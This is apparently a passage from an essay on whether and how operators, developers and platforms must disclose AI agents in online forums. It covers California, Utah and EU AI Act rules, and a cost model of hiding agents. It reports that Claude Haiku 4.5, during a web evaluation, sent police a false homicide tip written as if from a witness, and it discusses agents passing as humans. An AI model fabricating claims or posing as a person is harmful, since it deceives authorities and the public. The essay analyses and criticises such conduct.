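An operator might also argue that the agent does more good than harm. The road-safety agent could be better informed than most people in the town. If so, the members might be glad to have it, and the operator can ask them. An operator who doesn't disclose the agent because the members would probably refuse it is overruling them about their own forum.

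### Who has to do the disclosing

Most of the duty to disclose falls on the operator, who chose the forum, knows what the agent is for and can stop it. The model's developer usually doesn't know the forum exists, but can train the model not to pose as a person. Whoever writes the agent software can make the agent label itself by default. A platform can offer a standard label, as Reddit does, and remove agent accounts that avoid it, but it has to find them first.

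It is doubtful that the agent itself owes anything. A California law of September 2026 on public participation in government includes a finding that AI systems lack consciousness and moral agency (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text). A legislature can't settle that question by passing a bill, but a community can decide whom to hold responsible without an answer, because the operator is responsible either way. The agent still matters in practice because there may be nobody else present when it posts a comment. If neither its software nor its instructions provide for disclosure, there probably won't be any.

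### State laws in California and Utah

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in effect since 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the person using the bot intends to deceive the other person about the content of the communication and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

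This law doesn't cover the road-safety agent, because the agent sells nothing and, we assume, the town council sets the speed limits. If the town held a ballot on them, the agent would be trying to influence a vote. Even then, the operator might not meet the condition about deceptive content if the agent argued honestly and the operator hid only that the agent was an AI. The condition would be much more likely to apply if the agent invented a near miss on Mill Road.

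The definition of a bot leaves another gap because it covers only accounts where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The Zurich accounts might not have counted as bots, since a researcher approved and posted every comment.

The legislature had considered a broader rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), which analyzed the bill as it stood that March, that version covered any undisclosed bot used with the intention of misleading people. It would have applied to the road-safety agent if the operator meant members to take it for a person. It would also have required platforms to let users report such bots, to respond quickly and to send regular reports to the state's attorney general. The final law puts no duty on platforms.

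A bill to widen the law stalled in committee in August 2025. It would have required bots, including those that use generative AI, to identify themselves before any interaction, according to a summary by Legiplex. The laws California has passed since then are again mostly about commerce. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* describes a newly signed law requiring businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

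The September 2026 law, SB 1159, comes closer to the problem online communities have. It excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from the "persons" and "members of the public" who may comment at council meetings, request records or take part in rule-making. People can still use an agent for their own participation, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend a real person took part.

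One reason for the law was that Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 apparently AI-generated comments in 2025 opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the regulator (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159*, 2026). Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, arguing that it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud.

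They had a point about fraud. The law lets agencies check submissions with detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier Californian act. According to the committee, those tools cover images, audio and video, but the regulator received emails. The limit on volume seems more useful, because an agency can count submissions without knowing who wrote them. Under this law, the road-safety campaigner could have an agent draft a letter to the council but couldn't have it send a thousand. Neither rule applies to what the agent posts on the forum.

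Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if they ask. Amendments in effect since May 2025 added stricter duties for higher-risk interactions, such as those involving health data, financial data or legal advice. The road-safety agent has no customers, so the act doesn't appear to require it to answer truthfully when another member asks whether it is a bot.

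### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule applies whether or not a sale or an election is involved. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. A provider is the person or organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under their own name. The Commission's guidelines, published two weeks before the requirement took effect, apply it to AI agents and include bots on social networks and coding agents as examples. Article 50 therefore covers agents like MJ Rathbun and the road-safety campaigner's if their providers make them available in the EU or people there use the agents' output.

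Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Forum members would learn much more from the second disclosure than they do from most community labels. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the article itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, so a court might decide that the Commission had asked for too much.

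Each person has to receive the notice by their first interaction with the agent, in a form they will see. Small print doesn't count, and neither does a hidden machine-readable mark on its own. New readers can join a forum thread at any time, so an agent would probably need a visible label beside its name or on every comment. TomWikiAssist's notice on its user page might have fallen short, because editors could read and answer its messages elsewhere without opening that page.

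Who has to comply is less clear when a hobbyist builds the agent. A company that sells a finished agent is its provider. Free and open-source AI systems have to meet the same requirement, but people who publish only a component, such as a model or a tool, don't. A hobbyist who assembles an agent from such components may therefore become its provider. The guidelines don't cover that case, and their example of somebody building a system for their own use is a company or public authority.

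Deployers, roughly the organisations and professionals who use an AI system, have a separate duty. They must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the guidelines extend this to opinions and local issues. If a road-safety charity ran the agent, it would probably have to label the agent's comments. It would not need the label if someone with relevant knowledge checked the substance of each comment, including its facts, and the charity took editorial responsibility. The duty would not apply to an individual who ran the same agent as a purely personal project.

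Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect it. Those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Forums have no duties under Article 50 for what their members post, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels and help people detect AI content.

The act also leaves room for undisclosed experiments. It excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research, and its duty to disclose interactive systems doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. An experiment like the one in Zurich might qualify for both exceptions, which would leave research ethics as the main protection for the forum's members.

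Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Anyone can complain to the national authorities, but a forum member first has to suspect that an account is an undisclosed agent, and the authorities then have to find the agent's provider.

### Messages the operator doesn't know about

An operator can't disclose a message without knowing that the agent has sent it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) described several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody intended. In one, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a tip to the police through a form on a page about an unsolved murder.

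According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote in the tip that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out forms. Police said the tip, dated 18 July, had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

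Anthropic was both the developer and the operator here, and was presumably far better able to monitor the model than a hobbyist would be, but it couldn't have warned the police at the time about a message it hadn't noticed. An account label wouldn't have helped either, because the model hadn't created an account. The disclosure would have had to be in the tip itself. One line saying that an automated test by Anthropic had produced the tip would have let the police discard it and call the company the same day.

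Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They are examples that one company chose to publish, so they can't show how often agents post without their operators' knowledge. But they show that a list of forbidden actions can miss an obvious one. An operator could instead allow an agent to submit text only on named sites, which doesn't require anticipating every mistake. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

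The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Software that adds the notice automatically would be more reliable than an instruction, because it doesn't depend on the model to include the notice. An operator is still at fault for letting an agent post unmonitored, and ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who gave the agent internet access and kept no record of what it sent.

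Developers' own rules provide another safeguard. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave. The version published in January 2026 prohibits Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even when an operator has given it another name and personality.

A rule that forbids agents to deny being AI helps only if someone asks. Members of r/changemyview risked breaking a rule if they questioned whether another member was real, so an agent there might never have had to answer. A model can also pose as a person without denying that it is an AI, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it wrote to the police as if it were a witness. The Commission's guidelines go further by requiring an agent to disclose what it is both when someone asks and when the person it is talking to is likely to be confused.

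Communities could make the developers' rule more useful by allowing the question "Is this account automated?" or by having moderators ask it in private. An agent that follows the rule would then have to tell the truth or stay silent. Asking wouldn't work if the operator had told the agent to ignore such questions or had chosen a model without the rule, and a "no" wouldn't prove that the account was human. It would help most with operators who had never thought about disclosure.

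### Whether disclosure pays

An operator who does think about it may conclude that honesty is a bad bargain. As an illustration, let V be the value to the operator of having an agent take part, and let a be the chance that the community admits the agent if the operator discloses it. Let d be the chance that the community catches a hidden agent, and P the penalty if it does. Disclosing is worth aV on average. Hiding is worth V with probability 1 − d and costs P with probability d, so disclosure pays when:

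aV > (1 − d)V − dP

Suppose V = 1 and the community catches 90% of hidden agents, but its only penalty is removal. Hiding is then worth 0.1. If the community bans all agents, a is 0 and disclosure is worth nothing, so a self-interested operator will hide the agent even though it will probably be caught. If the community admits one disclosed agent in five, disclosure is worth 0.2, twice as much as hiding.

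Few communities could catch 90% of undisclosed agents. The table shows what share of disclosed agents a community would have to admit to make disclosure the better choice, at lower detection rates and with a penalty equal to V.

| Hidden agents caught | Share to admit, no penalty | Share to admit, penalty equal to V |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 10% | None |
| 50% | More than 50% | Any above zero |
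| 30% | More than 70% | More than 40% |
| 10% | More than 90% | More than 80% |

Penalties have little effect when detection is poor. If a community catches only one hidden agent in ten and admits no disclosed ones, the penalty has to exceed nine times what the operator gains from an undetected agent before hiding stops being worthwhile. A ban is far too small a penalty for an operator who can open another account. It is a heavier penalty if the operator would lose something hard to replace, such as an old account in good standing or a personhood credential.

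The formula also overstates the case for disclosure in some ways. It assumes that a hidden agent gains nothing if the community catches it. If the agent has already gained half the value by then, hiding in the 90% case is worth 0.55 instead of 0.1. If an operator runs ten hidden accounts, each with an independent 90% chance of being caught, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. And if stigma halves what a labelled agent can achieve, admitting one in five labelled agents only makes disclosure as good as hiding.

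None of this obliges a community to admit agents, because even honest ones take up members' time. A forum that wants only human members can reasonably accept that a ban will drive some agents into hiding. It could also offer disclosed agents limited access. The town forum, for example, might let any of them post in a single thread on road safety, which uninterested members could skip. If that access were worth a quarter as much to an agent's operator as full participation, disclosing would still be better for the operator than hiding when 90% of hidden agents are detected, even with no penalty for being caught.

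An offer to admit more disclosed agents could persuade the road-safety campaigner, whose arguments about braking distances work nearly as well when labeled as an agent's. It wouldn't persuade a marketer whose agent poses as a satisfied customer, because those posts work only while readers believe a customer wrote them. For operators like the marketer, the community has to rely on detection and penalties.
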